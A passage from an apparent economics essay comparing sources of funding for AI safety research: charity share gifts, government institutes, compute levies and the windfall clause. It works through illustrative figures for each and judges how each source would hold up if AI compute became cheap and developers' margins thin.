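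Selling shares early would protect a charity from this risk. The Ford Foundation sold its Ford shares between 1956 and 1974 and has survived many bad years for carmakers. The OpenAI Foundation would find this harder, since selling a large stake could lower the price of its remaining shares and might weaken its control of OpenAI. Lockups delay sales of Anthropic shares. Until donors sell, a fall in expected profits would reduce their gifts just as it made developers and their investors more reluctant to pay for safety.

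### Government institutes

Governments can pay for safety research from taxes on the whole economy, and cheap AI would make that more affordable even as developers' income collapsed. In the tenfold example with σ = 0.5, income from compute falls by 89%, but people's income rises by 9.6%. A government that taxed people's income at 35% and income from compute at 20% would collect about 7% more than before.

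Governments have so far spent little on AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and funds research, began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. By 2025 it reported funding of £66 million a year, or about 0.002% of British output. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for its American equivalent in 2024. Even the British figure is less than a tenth of the $1.2 billion a year that Anthropic's safety compute would cost in the earlier illustration.

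Budgets this small depend on political priorities far more than on tax revenue. A government could multiply them tenfold without noticeably raising taxes, or abolish them in a year when AI was booming. Public institutes also need developers to give them access to unreleased models, which money alone doesn't guarantee.

### Levies and the windfall clause

A levy could raise money for safety without politicians having to renew a budget every year. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has raised the idea of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. A 1% levy on Nvidia's sales would have raised about $1.2 billion in the quarter ending in October 2026, four times the illustrative cost of Anthropic's safety compute in the third quarter.

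The effect of cheaper compute on such a levy would depend on what the levy taxed. If the cost of compute falls by 90% and customers spend 67% less on it, a 1% levy on spending also raises 67% less. A levy of a fixed amount per unit of compute would raise roughly three times as much as before, because customers would use roughly three times as much compute. But a fixed charge that was originally 1% of the price would now add 10% to the price, so the industry would press the government to cut the charge.

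The best-known plan for sharing AI profits is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. A developer that signs it makes a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large compared with the world economy. Signing costs little in advance, because few companies expect to earn that much. The clause is meant mainly to spread the benefits of AI widely, and safety research is only one possible use of the money.

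In an illustrative schedule, a company gives nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045 has a world economy of $672 trillion and four developers with revenue of $10 trillion each. In that scenario, a company would owe its first payment only when its yearly profit passed $672 billion.

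| Outcome in 2045 | Yearly profit per developer | Yearly payment per developer |
|---|---|---|
| Four developers, 1% margin | $100 billion | $0 |
| Four developers, 30% margin | $3 trillion | $23 billion |
| One developer with all the sales, 50% margin | $20 trillion | $2.7 trillion |

In the first row, AI developers earn revenue equal to 6% of world output and owe nothing under the clause. Customers receive almost all the benefit of AI, so they could afford to fund safety research through taxes, but the clause doesn't apply to them. Lowering the threshold to 0.01% of world output would help only a little, because each developer would then owe 1% of about $33 billion, or $0.3 billion a year.

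The clause could also miss the companies earning the rents. Nvidia's profit in the quarter ending October 2026 amounts to $310 billion a year, more than 0.1% of world output. If Nvidia had signed, it would owe about $2 billion a year on this schedule, while the developers whose models pose the risks would owe nothing. Nvidia's payments could also disappear if compute became plentiful.

Even when the clause triggers payments, they probably come too late. A developer would most likely earn profits on that scale after building and selling extremely capable AI, when much of the research needed to make it safe should already be complete. The developer could borrow against an expected windfall, but lenders would want to be fairly sure it was coming.

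### Abundant AI with thin margins

| Source of funding | What determines its size | If AI is abundant and margins are thin |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of compute | How much compute developers run | Grows with compute |
| Levy on compute spending | Price times quantity | Falls if prices drop faster than use grows |
| Levy per unit of compute | Quantity | Grows, but becomes a larger part of the price |
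| Gifts of AI shares | Expected future profits | Fall early, possibly before revenue |
| Foundations with other assets | Wider financial markets | Change little |
| Government institutes | Taxes and political priorities | Become more affordable, if governments choose to pay |
| Windfall clause | Extraordinary profits | Pays nothing |

Government funding and a required minimum share of compute for safety would hold up best if developers' profits fell, and each provides something the other lacks. A compute quota doesn't pay researchers, so a developer short of money could meet it with large automated experiments that need few staff, even if other experiments would be more useful. Government funding can pay researchers, but while chips are scarce, a publicly funded institute may struggle to rent enough of them to study frontier models.

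A reserved share of compute could meet all the computing needs of the safety team in the earlier example, whose salaries rise by half. The team would still need $75 million a year for staff, which is most of the UK institute's yearly budget.
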